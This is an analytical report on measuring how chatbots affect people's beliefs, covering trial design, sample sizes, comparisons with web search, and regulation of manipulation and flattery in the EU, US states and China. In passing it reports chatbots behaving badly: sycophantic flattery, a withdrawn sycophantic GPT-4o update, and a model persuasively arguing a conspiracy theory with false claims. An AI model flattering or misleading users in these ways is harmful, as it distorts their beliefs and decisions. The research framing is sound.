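Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to say "I don't know" more often and wants to test whether this protects belief. Researchers could randomly assign people to the new version, the current version, web search, or a conversation about something unrelated. Everyone would rate a set of claims from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) before and after the session.

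Comparing the two versions shows whether the change helped. Web search shows what people might have learned without a chatbot, and the unrelated conversation shows how ratings change when nobody discusses the claims. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used an unrelated conversation as its control, with participants discussing fluoride, recycling, antibiotics or artificial sweeteners in the same chat interface as everyone else.

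Asking people how sure they are on a scale from 0 to 100 captures changes in confidence that a true-or-false question would miss. Wu and colleagues distinguish a belief switch, in which someone changes sides, from a belief shift, in which someone becomes more or less sure. A person who goes from 90% to 60% sure of a falsehood has moved towards the truth without switching. They also asked people which side the AI had taken, and found that those whose beliefs moved away from the AI's position had often misread it. Without that question, researchers could mistake confusion over a badly worded answer for healthy scepticism.

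The trial also has to include questions that the system gets wrong. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, ran 55 news items through their chatbot in advance and removed the six it misclassified. That was reasonable for studying whether good advice teaches people anything, but removing them meant the trial could not measure the harm from bad advice. A chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time would make only one error for every two people who asked ten questions each, so researchers could oversample the questions it gets wrong, analyse those separately, and weight the results to match ordinary use.

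A few weeks later, everyone would take another test without help. Their answers to claims from the first session would show whether their beliefs had lasted, and their answers to new claims would show whether they had become better or worse at judging for themselves. Researchers could also check whether participants had made the same mistakes, which individual scores would not reveal.

Researchers should preregister the main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter. Otherwise, readers may mistake a small trial that detects no effect for evidence that the design has no effect.

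### How many people it takes

Suppose the smallest effect that matters is 0.15 standard deviations, the threshold in the trial of sycophancy labels. If each group has n people, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But estimates vary from trial to trial, and 80% of them will be higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below the true effect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors from zero:

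d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n = 2 × (2.8/d)²

With d = 0.15, this gives about 700 people per group. The last column shows the number needed if beliefs measured beforehand explain 45% of the variation, as the British study of disclosure assumed.

| Smallest effect that matters (d) | People per group | With beliefs measured beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 860 |
| 0.15 | 700 | 380 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 220 |
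| 0.30 | 170 | 100 |

Some people will drop out of a trial that lasts weeks. Rani's team recruited 105 people and could analyse data from 67 of them, or 64%. At that rate, researchers would have to recruit about 1,100 people per group to end up with 700.

Showing that a design makes no meaningful difference takes more people. If the true effect is zero, a trial without earlier ratings needs about 930 people per group for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval will lie between −0.15 and 0.15.

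### Chatbots compared with web search

In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the 2024 general election. They estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the election to look for information relevant to their vote. They then ran a trial in which 1,147 other people rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19, researched two of the four topics using either a search engine or one of three chatbots, and rated the statements again. The ratings on the other two topics showed how each person's answers changed without research.

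After doing research, chatbot users and search users both became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by similar amounts. The chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on the task and the search users about 20. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, concludes in its summary that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse".

The claim that chatbots work as well as search needs more caution. On the scale of the statistical model, research improved discernment by 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbots could have been about a third less effective than search or about 50% more effective. To show equivalence, the interval has to lie inside the range of differences that the researchers chose in advance as too small to matter. They report instead that the interval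 fully enclosed this range.

In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to flatter or persuade, and neither instruction detectably changed what people learned. This is surprising, given how persuasive chatbots were in other experiments. It may be because the persuasive version argued for a randomly chosen side. If it moved half of its users towards the truth and the other half away from it, the average would hardly change. Researchers can detect these opposing shifts by also measuring how far people move towards the side the chatbot took.

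Similar experiments have compared chatbots with other sources of information. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, compared ChatGPT with Google Search and with no help. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot that answered from California's official voter guide, and compared it with a digital version of the guide in the weeks around the November 2024 vote. *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* compared GPT-4o with Google News among 922 people in the United States and India.

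| Experiment | Subject | What happened with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and Richey | US crime rates and vaccine safety | More learning than with no help, about the same as with Google, and better comprehension than with Google |
| Ash and colleagues | Ballot measures | Better answers to in-depth questions and less overconfidence |
| *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* | Political news | Larger reported gains in knowledge but lower discernment |

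The source documents may explain part of this difference. BallotBot worked from an official guide, whereas GPT-4o found less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News did. In the news experiment, people also reported learning more while their discernment fell, so researchers shouldn't rely on self-reported learning.

A search group that doesn't use AI is becoming harder to find, because search engines now write their own AI summaries. *The Decision to Verify* piloted a button that opened a version of DuckDuckGo without summaries, but participants ignored it and went to Google. The researchers then linked the button to Google's "web" tab, which leaves the summaries out, and checked the page for changes throughout the experiment. Such a group shows what people learn from web pages, but most people no longer search that way, so a trial could also include a group that uses ordinary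 search, summaries included.

### What is left after weeks

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to check claims for themselves. Participants in the United States, India and Singapore saw genuine photographs with false captions. A chatbot took some of them through five checking steps, asking a question at each, before it gave a verdict. Others saw links to sources, a written explanation, or no correction.

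Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group judged items slightly more accurately than the control group (d = 0.097, about 2,200 people). Links and written explanations had no detectable effect on accuracy, though all three corrections made people less willing to share false claims. A week later, when people judged items without help, none of the groups still had an advantage.

Jaidka and colleagues also suspect that the chatbot did some harm, because its users' scores fell by 0.10 more than the control group's on a five-point scale, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Since the chatbot group had started about 0.07 points ahead, most of the extra fall may be that early gain wearing off. The score also averages accuracy on true and false items, so becoming more suspicious of everything will raise the score of someone who sees mostly false ones.

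Rani's trial lasted four weeks. In each of three sessions, people judged news items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and then judged new items alone. Accuracy was 21 points higher with the chatbot's help, but accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than at the start. The researchers interpret this fall as a sign that people came to depend on the AI. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, though, so the trial doesn't show whether accuracy would have fallen without it. People may also have been tired after a long conversation. Accuracy at the beginning of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, and its fall of 6.8 points was not significant (the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7).

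Neither trial showed that talking to a chatbot built lasting skill or made people worse at judging. Changes in attitude can last longer. In one of the two trials in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a chatbot reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month.

Researchers have already studied people's social lives in longer trials of everyday chatbot use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to a companion chatbot or word games for three weeks, and participants did the daily task on an average of 6.6 days a week. Similar trials could include factual questions at the start and end for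 little extra cost.

### What each method can and cannot show

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether a process could distort belief under stated assumptions | How often it happens to real people |
| Single-session experiment | What one conversation does on average | Whether the effect lasts or builds up |
| Long-run trial | What weeks of use do, including to people's unaided judgement | Effects that spread beyond the participants |
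| Chat logs | What people ask and what chatbots reply in ordinary use | What people believe, or would have believed otherwise |
| Natural experiment | What a real product change did to many users | Which part of the change mattered, or whether something else caused the effect |

Single-session experiments also put people in a conversation they might never have had otherwise. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will still follow little political news when AI is widespread.

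Comparing randomly assigned groups also shows only the effect of being offered a chatbot, not the effect of how the conversation went. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) gives the example of a therapist and an internet troll who are both assigned to an uncivil chatbot. They will have quite different conversations, partly because of who they are. Researchers who compare people whose conversations went well with people whose conversations went badly therefore lose the benefit of randomisation.

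Even detailed chat logs can be misleading. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbot conversations with people who had posted toxic comments. Their later behaviour did not detectably differ from that of a control group, and those who had reflective conversations did not improve more than those who had hostile ones. But someone who read only the logs would probably have judged the chatbot a success, because a sizeable minority of these people reflected on their behaviour and some said they were willing to change.

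In a natural experiment, researchers use a change that somebody else made. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025, researchers who regularly surveyed the same people about their beliefs could have compared ChatGPT users with non-users before and after. If users' accuracy had risen by 5 points and non-users' by 2, the withdrawal might account for the 3-point difference. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if a big news story interested one group more. The method also requires survey data from before the change.

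### Effects that spread beyond the participants

A trial that assigns individuals to different designs can miss harms that spread from one person to another. If chatbot users write much of what non-users read, both groups will pick up the chatbot's errors, and the difference between them will stay small even as everyone's beliefs get worse. The trial can also miss harms that exist only in groups, as when each person becomes more accurate but they all now make the same mistakes.

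Researchers could detect such effects by randomly assigning whole schools or towns. They could also vary the share of people who use the chatbot, for example 20% of pupils in some schools and 80% in others. If pupils who never use it believe more of its errors in the 80% schools, the errors are spreading between pupils.

People in the same school resemble one another, so, as with correlated errors, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each school and ρ is the correlation between them. If m is 100 and ρ is 0.05, the factor is 5.95, and the sample for each design grows from 700 people to about 4,150, or 42 schools. When the outcome is the variety of beliefs within a school, each school counts as one observation. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between schools would then take 2 × (2.8/0.5)² ≈ 63 schools for each design.

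No published trial appears to have randomly assigned schools or towns to different chatbots and measured belief. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) comes closest, but its experiments were short and used small networks. Participants could revise their opinions after seeing their peers' ratings and reasons. Those whose peers included a bot were less likely to report that they had kept their original opinion, and more likely to give their peers' ratings or reasons as the cause of a change.

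A company could run a randomized trial fairly cheaply by releasing an update first in randomly chosen regions. The trial would still miss errors that return through training data, because a model trained on the whole web would spread them to every region.

### Children and people whom trials leave out

Children may be more vulnerable than adults because they are more likely to treat machines as people and know less that could help them recognize a wrong answer. There is little direct evidence on this, since the trials of persuasion, warnings and web search recruited adults. The mathematics experiment included high-school students, but it measured their exam performance, not their beliefs about the world.

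Five-year-olds can't easily rate their confidence from 0 to 100, so a trial with them would need different measures. Researchers could adapt the word-learning experiments by having a chatbot and a person give different names to an unfamiliar object and asking the child which name is right. They should analyse age groups separately, because younger children may respond differently to a confident speaker. For teenagers, it would be more natural to assign whole classes to different designs and retest them at the end of term.

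Adult samples also leave people out. Schirmer, Walter and Horvát (2025) argue in *Disparities by design* that misinformation research draws mostly on people in rich Western countries and treats poverty or discrimination as background variables. Black patients who distrust health agencies because of past medical racism, for example, may react differently to a link to a government website. Tools developed mainly in English may work less well in other languages. Their article is a commentary with no new data, but the news experiment in the United States and India found that the chatbot's effects differed by gender.

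A trial large enough to detect an effect in the whole population is usually too small to detect the same effect in a minority group. With 700 people per design, researchers can reliably detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations in the full sample. A minority that makes up 10% of the sample has only 70 people per design, so researchers can reliably detect only effects of about 0.47 standard deviations or more in that group. Detecting a difference of 0.15 between the effects on two equal halves of the sample would take 2,800 people per design, four times as many. Researchers therefore have to recruit extra people from the groups they are concerned about.

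Schirmer and colleagues also suggest auditing systems with simulated profiles, such as a Spanish-speaking immigrant and a low-income rural user. This would be cheaper and could reveal that a system gives some people worse information, but it could not show what real people in those groups would believe.

### Access to company data

Companies know when they change a model, can assign millions of users to different versions, and hold records of the conversations, while outside researchers usually have none of these advantages. In browsing data, such as those in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people click less when an AI summary appears. But Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of question than for others, so the summaries may not be the cause.

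Agarwal and Sen (2026) got round this with a browser extension that hid the summaries from randomly chosen people. According to PPC Land, the main comparison was between 396 people who saw Google's normal results and 374 for whom the extension hid the summaries for two weeks. A third group used Google's conversational AI Mode for every query. The trial's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, concerns how people engage with search results and publishers' pages. The same method could measure belief if participants also answered factual questions before and after the trial.

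Extensions limit who can take part, however. The researchers had to recruit people whose only browser was Chrome, and an extension would not reach someone who uses a chatbot's phone app. Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* says that the best approach would have been an experiment on millions of users in collaboration with Google, but the researchers did not have that access. Removing a feature can also understate the effect of introducing it, because people may keep beliefs and habits they formed while they had it.

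Independent researchers could do much more if companies gave them the exact dates of model changes, a way to assign consenting users to different versions, and logs that those users agree to link to their survey answers. A company should not be able to choose which results the researchers publish, since it could then allow only the favourable ones.

### Exposing people to falsehoods

To measure how many false claims people believe, researchers have to let some people believe them. Jaidka's team warned participants that they might see misleading content. The groups that received corrections saw the original captions during the study, but the team withheld the full written debriefing until after the second test because an earlier debriefing would have acted as another correction. Some people in the control group may therefore have believed a false caption for a week. Researchers who delay debriefing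 also need a way to reach people who drop out.

Debriefing may not undo all the harm. Rani and colleagues point to the continued influence effect, in which people keep reasoning from a claim after learning that it is false. Researchers can reduce the risk by planting only harmless errors, such as the wrong capital of a country, although people may accept these more readily than a false claim about their medicine. To study serious subjects without inventing new falsehoods, researchers can start with false beliefs participants already hold, as the conspiracy experiments did, or compare versions of a product people already use.

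Asking for consent affects the result, because people who expect false claims will probably read more carefully than usual. Participants could instead consent to a year of occasional studies, knowing that some may contain false claims but not which ones. They would then be less on guard in any one session, and the researchers could correct any false claims at the end of each study.

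## Laws and company rules

None of the laws described here requires a company to run trials like these before releasing a chatbot. Most forbid particular conduct, such as manipulating users or posing as a human, and the newest American ones mainly protect children. Companies promise more in their own published rules, but outsiders have few ways to enforce them.

### The European ban on manipulation

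The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. Under *Article 5* of the act, a system breaks the law only if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously notice, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
2. Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
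3. As a result, they make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a shop instructs its chatbot to falsely tell cancer patients that their drugs are poisonous, to get them to buy a herbal remedy instead. If a patient then stops her treatment, the shop meets all four conditions and risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A default summary of the Seattle strike that happens to lean left meets none of them. Nobody designed it to manipulate, and a reader whose opinion shifts has not made a harmful decision.

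Unintended flattery is harder to classify. Suppose a chatbot has learned from users' ratings to agree with people, and it tells a man he is right to stop taking his heart tablets. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. On that reading, the ban could cover his case, since the second condition counts effects as well as aims. The company could reply that behaviour nobody intended is not "purposefully" manipulative. The European Commission's guidelines on such questions are not binding, and *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment.

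So most unintended distortion escapes the ban more because of the last two conditions than because it lacks intent. Someone who becomes 90% sure of a claim that warrants 60% confidence has usually made no decision because of it and suffered no significant harm. According to the act's preamble, harm can build up over time, but a regulator would still have to show that it had. Zhong (2024), in *Regulating AI*, notes that critics find the protection inadequate and proposes revisions to the wording.

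### European rules on disclosure and powerful models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is already obvious. In the trials of warning labels, nearly everyone knew this without a notice, so the requirement probably changes few beliefs.

A related duty, to mark AI-generated text, images and sound in a form that software can detect, may do more. Developers could use the marks to keep AI-written text out of their training data, though not articles that people base on AI answers. (Amendments in 2026 gave systems already on the market a few extra months to comply.)

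The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, comes closer to regulating belief. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and lists four risks that developers must assess: cyberattacks; loss of control; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of "human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers.

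Unlike the ban, this definition includes beliefs that lead to no decision. A developer also has to consider what its model could do if other people used it, as in the persuasion experiments, before anyone is harmed. But "strategic" implies a plan, so the code fits a campaign that deploys thousands of persuasive chatbots much better than a popular assistant that agrees with its users.

### Companion chatbots in California and New York

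American states have concentrated on chatbots that act as friends or partners. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, covers systems that give humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. People use general assistants like ChatGPT for many other purposes, so the law may well cover them.

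If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must disclose that it is not. Operators must also have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law does not address accuracy or flattery. New York's 2025 law is similar, but according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025), its three-hour reminders are for users in general, not just minors.

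New York's newer law, S9051B, regulates what chatbots write. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), it covers nearly any conversational AI system, whether or not its maker calls it a companion. When the operator knows a user is under 18, the system may not flatter the user, act sycophantically, claim to be human, or offer opinions as its own, even if the user asks for them. It also may not use what the minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in an earlier session.

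The flattery rule addresses sycophancy where it originates, in the model's answers. The rule on old conversations could also help, because a chatbot that cannot recall a teenager's troubles has less material that could feed a delusional spiral. Legislators made the flattery rule stricter as the bill progressed. The January version, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), forbade flattery only when the chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety.

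Under the ban on opinions, if a pupil asks whether the Seattle strike was justified, the chatbot can describe what historians and strikers thought, which is close to Overton pluralism. But if she asks for the date of a battle, a reply such as "I think it was in 1415, but I'm not sure" might count as the system's own opinion. A cautious operator could remove such phrases, even though in earlier research first-person hedges made people less likely to rely on wrong suggestions.

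Others have noticed that New York's law is vague. In the Associated Press report *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, published by Boston 25 News, the policy analyst Justine Gluck asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Tech:NYC, an industry group, objects in Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) that the law could cut children off from tools that help them learn. The law exempts systems for research and technical assistance only if they cannot discuss anything else, so a general assistant that helps with homework would not qualify.

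### China's rules on human-like services

China's measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion beyond China's early focus on controlling content, towards harms such as addiction. It also said that much would depend on whether the rules covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final version covers services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction. It excludes customer service, knowledge questions and education where these involve no such interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Most of the factual questions discussed so far would therefore fall outside the measures.

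For the services they cover, the Cyberspace Administration of China's interim measures on human-like AI services (2026) ban excessive catering to users that makes them emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships. They also ban psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their interests. Like the European ban, these rules depend on a harmful result, so flattery that merely makes someone surer of a mistaken opinion would not clearly break them.

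| | Who is protected | Flattery | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulation | Everyone | Banned only if it meets all four conditions | Public authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| California's SB 243 | Users of companion chatbots, with extra protection for known minors | Not mentioned | Injured users, through the courts | At least $1,000 in damages per violation |
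| New York's S9051B | Known minors | Banned | The state attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, plus damages |
| China's measures | Users of services with continuing emotional interaction | Banned if it causes dependence and damages relationships | Government agencies | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), or closure of the service |

The penalties differ more than the table suggests. In New York, the operator of a flattering chatbot could owe $250 million if a court treated each of 10,000 known minors as a separate violation. In China, the fine would be small for a large company, so the power to close the service matters more.

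### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Companies' own documents cover adults and ordinary questions, which most of these laws leave out. *Model Spec* (OpenAI, first published in 2024 and often revised) and *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) describe how the companies want their models to behave, and both companies also use the documents in training.

| | OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025 versions) | *Claude's Constitution* (2026) |
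|---|---|---|
| Truth | Do not lie or deliberately leave out facts that would change the user's understanding. A confident wrong answer is worse than no answer | Tell no lies, including white lies. Do not mislead with true statements or selective emphasis. Match confidence to the evidence, even against official bodies |
| Balance | Describe significant views fairly, say how much support each has, and give them attention accordingly | Give balanced information on contested questions and usually keep opinions on heated political issues private, but avoid false balance |
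| Flattery | Do not change the facts to suit how the user phrases the question | Do not flatter, or encourage reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection |
| Users' own reasoning | Have no agenda, and respect users' right to reach their own beliefs | Encourage independent thinking, and be careful about influencing people because one model talks to so many |

The documents agree on most points, and both forbid misleading people with true statements (paltering) as well as lying. OpenAI ranks saying nothing above a confident error, which follows the same logic as the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The main difference, shown in the last row, is that Anthropic wants a model to actively strengthen users' reasoning, and gives the effect on a whole population as a reason, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on not interfering with that reasoning. Neither company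 makes users guess before they get an answer. Both let a model write a one-sided essay on request, since the user knows it is one-sided.

Like Overton pluralism, OpenAI's rule on balance doesn't specify whether support from the public or from specialists counts. The document gives extra weight to views with reliable sources, which suggests that support from specialists counts more.

### Checking whether models comply

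A company's published rules show what it is aiming for. When Costello and colleagues told models to promote a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released just after Anthropic published its constitution, argued for the theory persuasively and often made false claims. Someone who had read only the two companies' published rules would probably not have predicted this difference.

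Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) made such checks more systematic in *SpecEval*. They took more than 100 statements from companies' behaviour documents, wrote requests to test each one, and had the companies' own models judge the replies. Compliance differed between companies by up to 20 percentage points. A company has little reason to call the judge hostile when the judge is its own model, but that model may share the faults it is supposed to find.

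Such studies depend on researchers' interest and on public access, and companies have no duty to act on the results. Government testing has so far focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons. The European Commission has more power because, since August 2026, it has been able to demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself. However, it enforces the AI Act, not the companies' promises.

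Consumer protection law might fill part of this gap, because a company that advertises a dishonest product as honest may be deceiving its customers. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI under such laws, claiming that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Boston 25 News. If courts began to treat behaviour documents as promises to customers, companies would have a stronger reason to follow them, but also a reason to make them vaguer.

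### Neutrality as a condition of government contracts

The US federal government has used its own purchases to influence how models answer. President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, of 23 July 2025, allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

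In December 2025, the government's budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts. A company that breaks them and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

The first principle resembles ideas from research on calibration. Critics object mainly to the second, because whoever defines neutrality can use the definition to spread their own views. The order gives only one example of a dogma, and its introduction lists ideas related to it, such as systemic racism and unconscious bias. But some of the disputes these ideas raise are partly factual. For example, researchers disagree about whether discrimination explains part of a wage gap. A company that wanted to keep its contract would have a reason to play down one side of that dispute and less reason to correct a slant the other way. If it used the same model for the public,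 they would get the slanted answers too.

Supporters of the order reply that the government is a customer and, like any customer, can refuse a product it considers biased. The order itself warns against regulating private companies' models. Supporters also say that companies were already defining neutrality without answering to voters. The order cites an image generator that changed the race of historical figures. Americans' ratings of leading models' answers also suggest that the answers lean slightly towards the Democrats. A developer can still keep a value judgement if it discloses it.

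The last reply is the most persuasive, because disclosure lets users judge a slant for themselves without an official having to settle the dispute. The argument about customers works only if companies can serve the government separately from other customers. They can often do this by changing a model's instructions, which is much cheaper than retraining it, but outsiders would need to check that they had done so.

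China's rules show a more developed form of what the critics fear. The same measures that forbid manipulation also forbid human-like services to spread rumours, violate "socialist core values", or promote "historical nihilism", officials' term for accounts of history that undermine the Communist Party's own. Training data must also conform to the core values. A service could follow all these rules and still leave its users with false beliefs about their country's past.

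*价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"; Xin, 2026) compares China's draft with earlier laws in New York and California. According to Xin, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm, whereas China recognises that users are vulnerable and builds social values into the design. S9051B weakens this contrast because it also regulates design, but it doesn't require chatbots to give a particular account of history.

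Rules seem safer when they apply whichever side is correct, such as a rule that a model must state its uncertainty or treat matched requests from left and right alike. A rule that a particular idea is a dogma or a rumour seems dangerous because it settles the question in advance. Whether a model may contradict the government also matters. China can punish that under its rules, while the American order does not forbid it. An independent body could reduce the remaining danger by publishing its test questions and having people from different political parties judge the answers.

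### Comparing the ways to enforce good design

Governments have tools besides bans and purchasing rules. These tools apply at different steps between an AI system giving an answer and a person forming a belief from it, and companies have stronger reasons to resist some than others.

| Lever | Step it reaches | Commercial reason to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on flattery or manipulation | The answer itself | Strong, because users prefer agreeable chatbots |
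| Labels | How the system presents the answer | Weak for "this is AI", stronger for a label that reveals a sales aim |
| Required testing | The answer, or the user's belief if the tests include people | Moderate, because tests cost money, delay releases and create a record of faults |
| Independent audits | The same steps as testing | Stronger, because the company no longer controls the findings |
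| Liability | Whichever step caused a provable injury | Strong, because the cost is hard to predict |
| Competition and public provision | What people pass on, by keeping several sources in use | Strong for the largest companies, weak for their rivals |

The fight over S9051B fits the first row. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version as far too broad. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that the bill's Assembly sponsor described significant opposition from tech and business groups. This opposition does not show that the companies were protecting flattery, since the bill restricted much else.

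Existing testing rules do not yet cover what users come to believe. China's measures require a provider to submit a safety assessment before it launches a human-like service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment includes training data, protection of children and responses to users in crisis. Adding a test of users' beliefs would be a fairly small change for a company that already has to collect data for the regulator, but it would be risky if the regulator also decided which beliefs were correct.

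A company that runs its own tests can choose easy questions, which is the main argument for independent audits. California passed a law in September 2026 that requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risks to children, show how they have tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit of their compliance. An auditor can still be lenient to keep a client who might otherwise hire someone else next year. Having a regulator assign the auditors would help, as would publishing their results and measuring users' beliefs as well as the chatbot's answers.

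Liability law doesn't require officials to approve a model in advance, but it handles small, widespread distortions badly. SB 243 lets people sue only if they have suffered an "injury in fact". Someone who has become too sure of a false idea about inflation would struggle to show one, and so would each of a million people in the same position. Causation is difficult to prove even in serious cases. The January version of New York's bill would have let injured people sue and required courts to presume that a chatbot had contributed to self-harm it had encouraged, unless the company showed otherwise. The law as passed leaves enforcement to the attorney general and gives injured people no express right to sue.

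Strict liability for every error could also make answers worse. To avoid lawsuits, a company might have its chatbot hedge every answer or refuse medical questions. Companies would have less reason to do this if they were liable only for negligent falsehoods, as in the truthfulness standard that Evans and colleagues proposed.

Competition can reward accuracy when customers can check it, as a business buying a research tool can. It is less helpful against flattery, because a company that makes its chatbot franker may lose users to one that doesn't. A ban on flattery that applies to every company removes that disadvantage. A chatbot provided by a public body doesn't need to please customers. Swiss public institutions released an open language model called Apertus in 2025, and BallotBot's results with California's official voter guide are encouraging. A public chatbot could add an independent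 source, but the objection to state-defined neutrality applies to it too. It would be safer if it were run independently of ministers, like a public broadcaster, and were one source among several.
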